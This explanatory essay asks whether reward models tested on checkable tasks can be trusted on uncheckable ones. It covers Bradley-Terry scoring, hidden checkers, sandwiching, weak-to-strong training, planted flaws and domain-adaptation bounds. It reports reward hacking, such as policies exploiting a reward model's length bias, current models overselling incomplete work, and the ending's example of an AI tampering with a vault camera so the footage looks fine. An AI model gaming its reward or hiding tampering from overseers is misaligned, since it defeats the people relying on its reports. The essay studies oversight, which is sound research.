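# Whether testing reward models on checkable tasks justifies trusting them on uncheckable ones

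## What is a reward model, and why test it on tasks with known answers?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a request and an AI system's response and returns a score for the quality of the response. Developers use these scores to train the system to give higher-scoring responses, or to pick the best of several responses it has already produced. Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*. The approach became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It suits chatbots because programmers can't write rules for much of what people want from them, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply.

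If nobody can say for certain which of two responses is better, researchers can't check whether a reward model has scored them correctly. They therefore test reward models on tasks where they know the right answer, such as mathematics problems, programs, games, and documents in which they have planted errors. They hide the answer from the reward model, count how often its verdict is right, and treat a good result as a reason to trust the model on other work. The test doesn't measure the model's accuracy on that other work, so this inference can be wrong.

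### Preference training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the standard method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then have people read two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

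The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives two responses the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 > 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the response people chose. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 does not by itself mean that a response is good. Given two worthless research proposals, the reward model will still score one above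 the other.

Other designs include outcome reward models, which learn from labels that mark whole answers as correct or incorrect, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a response and writes a verdict. All of these models are learned, so they can be wrong in ways nobody intended.

The policy trains against whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, write the objective of the last step as

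$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses $y$ to requests $x$. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ drifts from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers add the penalty because the score is only a proxy for quality, and a policy trained hard enough to raise the score ends up giving poor answers that score well. The Chinese company MiniMax ran into this problem while building its reasoning model M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its reward model scored long answers above better short ones, and testing and correcting the reward model beforehand often failed to keep this bias out of training.

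### Training against a checker

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned scorer. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's final answer with it and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a program is a *checker* (much of the literature says "verifier"), and training on its output is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI coined the term in fall 2024 in their work on the Tülu 3 models. DeepSeek R1 made the method popular soon afterwards.

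*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to building test tasks, requires a checker program to be all but certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. The guide also offers a rough test of whether a task is specified well enough: if two experts each wrote a checker from the problem description alone, any solution that passed one should pass the other. A request such as "make this game more fun" fails this test, and the guide rejects such tasks.

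MiniMax trained M1 with both checkers and reward models, and the way it divided tasks between them suggests where the boundary lies in practice. Checkers scored competition mathematics, 41 kinds of logic puzzle, competitive programming and repairs to real software. A generative reward model scored about 25,000 general tasks. Some of these, mostly in science, had objective answers, but the answers could be written in so many forms that a rule-based checker misjudged them, so the reward model compared each response with the known answer. The rest, such as creative writing, had no correct answer.

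MiniMax had to test its reward model differently on tasks with and without known answers. Where answers were known, the reward model chose one of N responses to each problem, and MiniMax compared how often it chose a correct one with the share of problems on which at least one of the N was correct. A perfect judge would make the two figures equal. Creative writing has no known answers, so MiniMax used blind preference judgements from several annotators instead. This second test measures the reward model's agreement with people, which is a good substitute for agreement with the truth only where people judge well.

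### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed in 2024 placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines crisp tasks as those with clear criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

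People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in a picture, which people do correctly even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus. They put writing in the same group, because readers' reactions are a reliable training signal even though readers cannot state the rule for a good paragraph. They call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Their central example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether an AI model is safe. They also point to the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium through which light travelled, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence.

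This division matters for reward models because training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit scores to how often people chose each response. If people make random slips but prefer the better response 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put that response about 0.4 points ahead. If a shared misconception leads 60% of them to prefer the worse response, the worse response comes out ahead by the same amount. For example, a reward model trained on the preferences of physicists in 1880 would have scored aether theories highly. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise in both cases, so it doesn't correct the error caused by a shared misconception.

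Some tasks without a ready checker can still be checked. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "hard to verify" is no more a natural kind than "birds that are not ravens". A commenter there singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify. These are the easy case for testing, since a tester with enough money can buy the answers. Here, a task counts as uncheckable only if no trusted verdict is available when someone needs it. A research proposal may qualify even though the finished study will settle much of the question years later.

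Developers need the reward model most on uncheckable tasks, because on checkable tasks they can use a checker instead. But they can test it properly only on checkable tasks. Bad scoring of hard-to-check work already seems to do harm. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), complains that current models oversell incomplete work, and suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training.

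### From known answers to unknown ones

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a reward model to rank research proposals, such as proposals for studying whether an AI model is honest. It cannot check the ranking, so it tests the reward model on programs, which it can check. The reasoning behind this test has four steps.

1. The laboratory chooses tasks with known answers. It takes 200 programming problems, each with a set of unit tests, which run a program on fixed inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For each problem it finds one program that passes and one that fails.
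2. It hides the answers. The reward model receives the problem and the two programs, but neither the tests nor their results.
3. It measures the reward model by counting how often the passing program gets the higher score. Say this happens in 190 of the 200 pairs, or 95%, where guessing would give about 100.
4. It concludes that the reward model is a good judge of technical work, and lets it rank the proposals.

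The 95% figure was measured on those pairs of programs. Applying it to proposals assumes that the reward model errs on proposals about as often, and in the same ways, as it does on programs. That assumption is open to doubt because a patient enough reader could find a bug in a program's text, while whether a proposed study will reveal dishonesty depends on facts about AI models that the proposal doesn't contain and its readers may not know. A bad result wouldn't automatically carry over either, since a reward model trained on readers' preferences may rank essays well and programs badly.

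Part of the problem is that tasks with known answers are unusual. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that test suites such as HCAST, a collection of software tasks for AI agents, contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overstate what AI systems can do on long projects. Even within mathematics, requiring a checkable answer excludes some kinds of problems. When MiniMax assembled its dataset, it removed proofs, multi-part questions and true-or-false questions, and kept only problems whose answers its checker could parse. These exclusions and a difficulty filter reduced hundreds of thousands of problems to nearly 50,000. A reward model that did well on this set would have shown skill on problems with short final answers, but not on proofs.

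### What is supposed to transfer

Step four is ambiguous. The laboratory might be drawing a conclusion about the reward model, the recipe used to train it, or the policy trained against it, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

In the example, the same reward model that scored programs now scores proposals, with no further training. The conclusion holds only if whatever the reward model picks up on in programs also tracks quality in proposals. It might have learned to spot an index that runs one past the end of a list, which is no use on a proposal, or to notice when a conclusion does not follow from its premises, which might be very useful. A score of 95% on programs does not distinguish these two cases.

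A more cautious laboratory would transfer the training recipe, meaning the way of collecting comparisons, the training objective and the instructions to the judge. It would ask researchers to compare proposals and train a new reward model on their choices. Success with programs would then be evidence that the recipe extracts what the labels contain. But unit tests can supply the labels for programs, while the labels for proposals come from people, and a good recipe will reproduce any misconception those people share. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on them in its research on supervising AI work that people struggle to judge. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels do not benefit from reasoning, which left its techniques little to improve. If so, choosing only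 tasks with labels had again produced an unrepresentative set.

The policy's skill is separate from both. A laboratory might train a policy on checkable work and hope that it also becomes good at uncheckable work, with no reward model ever scoring a proposal. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as training on a proxy, where a policy learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it can then design a new experiment that reveals dishonesty. But nobody can measure whether this has worked without some way of evaluating the new experiments.

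Yin and colleagues measured a milder version of this transfer, in both directions between mathematics and conversation. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm on 5,000 requests each, varying only the requests and the source of the reward.

| Training | Competition mathematics (% correct) | Open-ended conversation (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
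| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model never received a reference answer. Training on mathematics helped conversation too, but only about half as much. The first result does not establish that the reward model can tell right mathematics from wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. But Lambert thinks this kind of training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, in which case a reward model that judges mathematics poorly might have done as well. The conversation scores, including the gap between 29.9 and 61.2, are also uncertain, because another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, decided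 which responses won, and there were no known answers to check its decisions against.

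## How are tests with known answers built?

A tester needs tasks that resemble the uncheckable ones but have known answers. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the difficulty in a February 2023 workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He wanted test tasks to come from the real world, so that the test measures something people want done. They should also be too hard for people to judge without help, since otherwise nobody needs an AI judge. And they should have ground truth, so that the tester can tell whether a verdict is right.

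These requirements conflict because ground truth for real work usually comes from people who can judge it, and people can't provide it for tasks that are too hard for them to judge. Testers could invent hard tasks with built-in answers, such as logic puzzles, but those wouldn't measure real work. Researchers use four designs to address this problem. In each, they withhold the ground truth from the person or model under test and use it afterwards to calculate a score.

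### Hidden checkers

In the simplest design, which the laboratory used on its 200 pairs of programs, the tester compares the reward model's scores with a checker's hidden verdicts. The verdicts come from unit tests for programs, from a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal proof) for theorems, and from the final result for games. Leike pointed out that people can train a chess system without understanding its strategy, because they only need to see who won.

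The score depends on how the tester chooses the outputs. Guessing scores 50% on pairs like the laboratory's, but the baseline for single programs can be much higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are correct. A reward model that approves all 1,000 agrees with the checker 90% of the time. Its *precision*, the share of approved programs that are correct, is also 90%, and its *recall*, the share of correct programs that it approves, is 100%. But its detection rate is zero, because it finds none of the 100 faulty programs.

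Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this design with invented tasks. They trained language models to say whether an answer was flawed and to write a criticism of it. The problems included adding two six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, and finding values that make a logical formula true. Hand-written programs checked whether each answer was right and whether each criticism was valid. For example, if a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, a valid criticism is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The team could adjust the number of digits or words to make the tasks hard but possible for most of its models. The answer key is close to perfect, but people don't need language models for tasks like adding six-digit numbers.

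Hidden checkers can also grade realistic work, such as software repairs, but they measure only the qualities they test. A program can pass every unit test and still be slow, insecure or unreadable to colleagues. A reward model that always matches the checker has learned to predict test results, which is only part of judging a program.

### Sandwiching

When experts can judge a task, they can supply the correct answers. Cotra (2021) proposed *sandwiching* in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than one group of people and worse than another, then see whether the weaker group can reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback. Then people who can't program try to train it equally well, perhaps with AI tools that explain the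 code to them. In another, people who barely know French try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people did.

The non-experts are not allowed to see the experts' judgements. In a comment on the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version in which no data from the experts is used in training. The experts check the model only after the non-experts are convinced that it does the task well. The non-experts are then in the same position as a developer with an uncheckable task, who has to decide without an answer key when a model is good enough. The score is the gap between what the non-experts achieved and what the experts can achieve.

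In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic. They took exam questions on school, university and professional subjects from the MMLU benchmark, and questions about stories of some 5,000 words from the QuALITY benchmark. Participants had five minutes to read a story that normally takes 15 to 30, which turned competent readers into non-experts. They could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters but could not retrain it. The team marked the answers with the benchmarks' answer keys instead of calling in experts.

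| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with a reward model picking the best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat the reward model's picks by about 10 points on both benchmarks but scored well below the experts. The human figures come from only four people on each benchmark. Bowman and colleagues hired five per benchmark but excluded one each time who scored higher unaided (84% and 89%) than the model, because the design requires non-experts who know less than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which the full design forbids. This probably helped participants little, because accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average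 between the first and second half of the questions.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy was 75%. When the pooled vote of all four reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Without an answer key, a developer would see their confidence but couldn't check their accuracy.

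Sandwiching tests a way of producing judgements, so a reward model trained on those judgements would still need its own test. Leike noted that the design also works only where trusted experts exist. Cotra expects that methods that worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of skill, would probably keep working on tasks where a model has overtaken every expert. A sandwiching experiment can't confirm this, because it would need experts who are better than the model at those tasks.

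### Weak-to-strong training

Experiments with people are slow. Ansh notes on LessWrong that a tester can withhold the ground truth, as in sandwiching, but replace the human with a weaker language model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had developed this four-step method at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels. This model, the weak teacher, then labels a fresh set of examples and makes some mistakes.
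2. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.
4. They test all three models on new examples, using the ground truth.

The student never sees a correct label in training. The score measures how much of the distance between teacher and ceiling it covers anyway, and Burns and colleagues call it the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

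$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. A PGR of 1 means training on the faulty labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same steps and formula. The formula also applies to the sandwiching results. With people alone as the teacher and experts as the ceiling, people working with the model recovered 0.55 of the gap on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY.

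The ratio doesn't show how much the student gained. A teacher at 88%, a student at 88.8% and a ceiling of 90% also give 0.4, though the student gained less than one point. If the teacher already matches the ceiling, the formula divides by zero. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, left out four of its 25 datasets because all three models got almost everything right.

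A student can beat the teacher whose labels it copies. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because a large model has already learned much of the task from its general training, so the labels only have to draw out what it knows. The teacher's mistakes may be harder to learn. With unlimited data the student would learn them too, and the PGR would fall to zero. In practice, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the mistakes.

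This can let the ground truth leak. If researchers stop training when the student does best against the correct labels, they have used information that nobody would have on an uncheckable task. Burns and colleagues found that this added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. EleutherAI avoided the leak by using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop and keeping the correct labels for the final test. The ground truth can also leak when researchers try many methods and keep those that score best against it. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the ground truth many times, so they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks during development.

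The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, where the best first move is known, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as large as the student, and almost nothing when the teacher was very small. On reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student. No method worked well on all three kinds of task.

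Only the 10% figure directly concerns reward models, and it has the weakest ground truth. The labels treated as correct were people's choices between pairs of ChatGPT responses, so a student that recovered the whole gap would also have learned any misconception those people shared.

Burns and colleagues give two more reasons the design may make a method look better than it is. A small model's mistakes may differ from the mistakes people would make when judging a much more capable system, and may be harder to imitate. The large model was also trained on a great deal of human writing that contains good answers to such tasks, whereas a future system might have no examples of work beyond human ability.

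### Planted flaws

In his talk, Leike proposed a design that comes closer to meeting all three requirements, and credited the idea to his colleague William Saunders. The tester takes a real request and a real response, for example from ChatGPT, and makes a second version of the response with an error added, so the tester knows which version is worse. Each judge sees one version, chosen at random, and has to say whether it contains the planted error or, better, find it. Some judges work alone and others have an AI assistant. The score is the detection rate, and the difference between the two groups shows how much the assistant helped.

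A tester can plant an error in an answer to a real request, and then knows the error is there. The tester can make the error as subtle as necessary, for instance by discarding every error that people find unaided. To test a reward model directly with the same material, the tester has it score both the original and the altered answer, and counts how often the altered one scores lower.

Some judges have to see unaltered responses, because a judge who calls everything flawed would otherwise get a perfect detection rate. But the tester knows only that the altered version is worse than the original, and the original may have errors of its own. When a judge objects to an original, someone still has to check whether the objection is right. The design therefore measures missed errors much better than false alarms.

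Saunders and colleagues had already used planted flaws in 2022, with summaries of short texts. A person wrote one honest summary and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and a model wrote a third. Different people then looked for faults in each summary, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. People with the criticisms found about 50% more faults, but they might only have been accepting bad suggestions. The planted flaws helped to test this. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each give or take five points. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when people had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra objections were about as sound as the others.

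A test built by planting errors depends on how the tester plants them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Bugs made this way may not resemble the ones models make by themselves.

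An audience member at Leike's talk also pointed out that a judge might score well by noticing that a response had been edited, without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. One precaution would be to make harmless edits to the unaltered responses too, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which ones had a flaw inserted.

That precaution is less effective when an AI system plants the errors. Leike said this system should be as strong as the assistant that helps the judge, so that the assistant can understand the errors. But a model may recognise the kind of error it would invent itself. The judge could then ask the assistant whether a response looks like one with a planted flaw, and the test would measure this recognition instead of the ability to find real errors.

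### When the answer key is wrong

Every design needs reliable answers to check against, and even widely used sets of answers contain mistakes. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilot runs, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones. McAleese and colleagues report that their AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

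Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, rule-based checkers can reject correct answers because a right answer can be written in many forms. MiniMax had the same problem with science questions. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied math-verify, a widely used program that compares a model's answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. The program failed to match −4*in* with −4*ni* when the two answers used different typesetting codes for the letter *i*. It also rejected a correct formula because the model had called a counting variable *m* where the reference answer had *n*.

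To test whether a language model would compare answers more reliably than math-verify, the team had two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, answer hard problems. Both math-verify and OpenAI's model o3 then compared these answers with the reference answers. The team sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 that only math-verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people from a group of eight judged each answer, and the team kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict.

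On these 168 answers, math-verify agreed with the human verdicts 5.95% of the time, o3 94.05% and GPT-OSS-120B 95.24%. Smaller models tested as checkers agreed between about 82% and 95% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that math-verify rejected 70 of the 75 correct answers and accepted 88 of the 93 wrong ones.

The 5.95% is math-verify's accuracy only on answers where the two checkers disagreed, which were the only ones the team chose. Exactly one checker was right each time, so their scores have to add up to 100%. If the checkers agreed on 90% of all the answers and were always right when they agreed, math-verify would be right about 91% of the time overall. Its real overall accuracy is unknown, because nobody labelled the answers on which the checkers agreed, and they may sometimes make the same mistake. The figures also leave out the 32 answers on which the two human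 judges disagreed, which were probably among the hardest.

The choice of checker had a large effect on training when the problems had complex mathematical answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on such problems, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. The model's average score across their benchmarks was 13.3% before training. It rose to 16.3% with math-verify and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B, but fell to 9.5% with a small specialised model as the checker, although that checker had agreed with the human verdicts on 83% of the 168 disputed answers. When the training problems had mostly numerical answers, all three checkers led to averages between 28.7% and 30.5%.

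The reference answers for the complex problems came from a model too. GPT-OSS-120B tried each problem eight times, and the team kept the most common answer if at least five attempts agreed on it. If five attempts make the same mistake, that mistake ends up in the answer key. Such errors can make a worse reward model score higher than a better one. If 5% of the key is wrong, a reward model that always judges correctly scores 95%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the key scores 100%.

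## What must be true for a good test result to transfer?

Even with a flawless answer key, a test only measures how often the reward model errs on the test cases. The laboratory that tested its reward model on 200 pairs of programs needs to know how often the model will err when it ranks research proposals.

Call the checkable tasks $S$ and the uncheckable tasks $T$. Each is a probability distribution, meaning a collection of cases together with how often each one comes up. A case $x$ is a request with two responses, and $h(x)$ is the response that the reward model scores higher. The better response is $f_S(x)$ on checkable tasks and $f_T(x)$ on uncheckable ones. The two error rates are then

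$$e_S(h) = \Pr_{x \sim S}[h(x) \neq f_S(x)], \qquad e_T(h) = \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \neq f_T(x)]$$

and the representativeness assumption is that they are close:

$$|e_T(h) - e_S(h)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the laboratory can tolerate. The laboratory measured $e_S$ at 5% on 200 pairs, but that is a small sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. Testing more pairs would narrow that range but would not reduce the gap between $e_S$ and $e_T$.

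The full assumption also requires a reward model to make the same kind of errors on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones. Suppose two reward models each err on 5% of proposals, one at random and the other whenever a proposal oversells its method. The second is more dangerous, because a policy can learn to oversell. The formulas below cover only the error rate.

### Different cases or a different standard

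The error rate can change because the mix of cases changes, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, or because the standard for a good answer changes, which they call *concept shift*. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user. The new user may receive more newsletters, which changes the mix. The user may also want newsletters that the first group considered spam, which changes the right verdict on the same email.

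Both can happen to a reward model. If the laboratory tests it on short programs and then uses it on long ones, the mix changes, but a program that crashes is still bad. The standard changes if the laboratory tests the model against unit-test results and then uses it to choose code that colleagues will have to maintain for years. An unreadable program that passes its tests is then good by $f_S$ and bad by $f_T$.

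With research proposals, it is hard even to tell which kind of change has happened. To measure concept shift, a tester compares $f_S$ and $f_T$ on the same case, but unit tests give no verdict on a proposal, so $f_S$ has no value there. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that if $T$ contains cases outside the range of $S$, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value, and nobody can estimate it from data. They propose pairing cases in $T$ with similar cases in $S$ and comparing the right answers within each pair. This makes the measure well defined, but calculating it requires right answers for $T$, which an uncheckable task doesn't have.

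### Reweighting the test results

If only the mix changes, the tester can correct for it. Let $\mathrm{err}(x)$ be the chance that the reward model errs on case $x$. Then

$$e_T = \sum_x T(x)\,\mathrm{err}(x) = \sum_x S(x)\,\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}\,\mathrm{err}(x)$$

The weight $T(x)/S(x)$ makes a tested case count for more if such cases are more common in $T$ than in $S$, and for less if they are rarer. The tester needs verdicts only for cases from $S$, but also needs a sample of cases from $T$, without verdicts, to work out the weights.

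Suppose most of the laboratory's ten errors were on long programs, and it now wants to judge a collection in which 80% of the programs are long.

| Programs | Pairs tested | Errors | Error rate | Share of $S$ | Share of $T$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 3 | 2% | 75% | 20% | 0.27 |
| Long | 50 | 7 | 14% | 25% | 80% | 3.2 |

The three errors on short programs now count as 0.8 and the seven on long programs as 22.4, for a total of 23.2 errors in 200 pairs. That is an error rate of 11.6%, more than twice the raw rate of 5%. The new figure is less certain because it depends mainly on the 50 long-program pairs, whose true error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

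This kind of correction is reliable only if each case has the same right answer in $S$ and $T$, and every case that can occur in $T$ can also occur in $S$. If a case never occurs in $S$, its weight requires dividing by zero, and there is no test result to apply the weight to.

The calculation may produce an error rate even when the second condition fails. If the laboratory describes each case only by its length, it will find programs as long as its research proposals, and it can reweight by length to calculate an error rate for proposals. That rate is meaningful only if no other difference between programs and proposals affects the reward model's errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes reweighting as one of several ways to estimate a model's performance without new labels, and notes that researchers have studied these methods mainly under strong assumptions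 about where the change in the data comes from.

A good test result can also fail to transfer within a single field. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a distribution shift may look harmless on labeled cases and hide much worse performance in groups whose labels are systematically missing. MiniMax's mathematics problems carry this risk because the company removed proofs from them.

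### Cases unlike anything in the test

Suppose a reward model judges 300 checked cases without an error. If its true error rate on $S$ is $e_S$, the chance of this result is $(1-e_S)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $e_S$ is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that $e_S$ is below about 1%.

Now suppose that 70% of $T$ consists of cases like those in $S$, in the same proportions, and that the other 30% is unlike anything in $S$. The 1% limit holds for the familiar cases. The test sets no limit on the unfamiliar ones, so a guarantee has to allow for errors on all of them:

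$$e_T \le 0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.307$$

The guaranteed limit on the error rate for $T$ is about 31%, and more testing on $S$ hardly lowers it. With 3,000 error-free cases, the limit on $S$ drops to 0.1%, but the limit on $T$ drops only to 30.1%. To guarantee an error rate below 5% on $T$ after 300 error-free cases, the laboratory would need the unfamiliar share to be about 4% or less.

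The 31% is an upper bound that assumes the reward model errs on every unfamiliar case, and the real rate may be far lower. Choosing at random between two responses would pick the better one half the time, which would bring the figure down to about 16%. But a reward model can do worse than chance, as one trained on the preferences of nineteenth-century physicists would have done on questions about the aether.

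### The domain-adaptation bound

The 31% calculation needs someone to decide which cases are unfamiliar. Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on this decision:

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The terms depend on $H$, the set of all rules the reward model could have learned. The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares how often two rules disagree on $S$ with how often they disagree on $T$. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of rules in $H$. The last term, $\lambda$, is $e_S(h^*) + e_T(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the rule in $H$ with the lowest combined error on the two kinds of task.

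The proof is short.

1. When the reward model $h$ errs on a case in $T$, either $h^*$ errs too or the two disagree. So $e_T(h)$ is at most $e_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree on $T$.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on $S$ plus $\frac{1}{2}d$, by the definition of $d$.
3. When $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a case in $S$, at least one of them is wrong. So they disagree on $S$ at a rate of at most $e_S(h) + e_S(h^*)$.
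4. Adding these up gives $e_S(h) + \frac{1}{2}d + e_S(h^*) + e_T(h^*)$, and the last two terms are $\lambda$.

For example, if the error rate on $S$ is 5%, the divergence is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, then the error rate on $T$ is at most 19%.

A laboratory can estimate the first two terms. The test gives $e_S$. The laboratory can estimate the divergence from unlabelled cases alone by training a classifier to tell cases in $S$ from cases in $T$. The classifier must be flexible enough to represent any disagreement between two rules in $H$. If it does no better than chance, the divergence is near 0, and if it is always right, the divergence is 2, the maximum.

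The laboratory can't estimate $\lambda$ this way, because $\lambda$ includes the error of $h^*$ on $T$, and measuring that error requires right answers on $T$. With enough of those answers, the laboratory could measure the reward model's error on $T$ directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues expected $\lambda$ to be small in the applications they had in mind, such as recognising parts of speech, because a word used as a noun in a newspaper is also a noun in a medical report. They could support that judgement from experience with language, but nobody has comparable experience of whether a rule for judging programs also works for judging safety research.

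A small divergence also cannot make up for a large $\lambda$. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show this with evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. $S$ consists of the odd points, where the right answer is always 0, and $T$ consists of the even points, where it is always 1. Each available rule is a threshold that answers 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right of it. A threshold with its cut-off at the far left makes no errors on $S$ and gets at least five of the six points in $T$ wrong. With more and closer points, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the error on $T$ approaches 100%. The standard never changes on a shared case, because $S$ and $T$ share no cases. No threshold does well on both sets, so $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the bound still holds. They also prove that a small $\lambda$ and an unchanged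 standard do not guarantee a low error on $T$ when the divergence is large.

A modern reward model is a very large network, so some setting of its parameters may judge both programs and proposals well, which would make $\lambda$ small. But a set of rules rich enough to contain such a rule will also contain pairs of rules that agree on every program and disagree on every proposal. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% on proposals. In the earlier example with 30% unfamiliar cases, a set $H$ that includes every possible rule has $\lambda = 0$ and half the divergence equal to 0.3, so the bound is 1% plus 30%, the same 31% as before.

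### Two reward models that pass the same tests

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two rules that training could plausibly produce, which agree on the cases people can check but can disagree on the others. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by choosing complicated sequences of actions. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences would end with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with, so that the footage still looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast that footage correctly. The developers therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple scenes, where people are sure of the answer.

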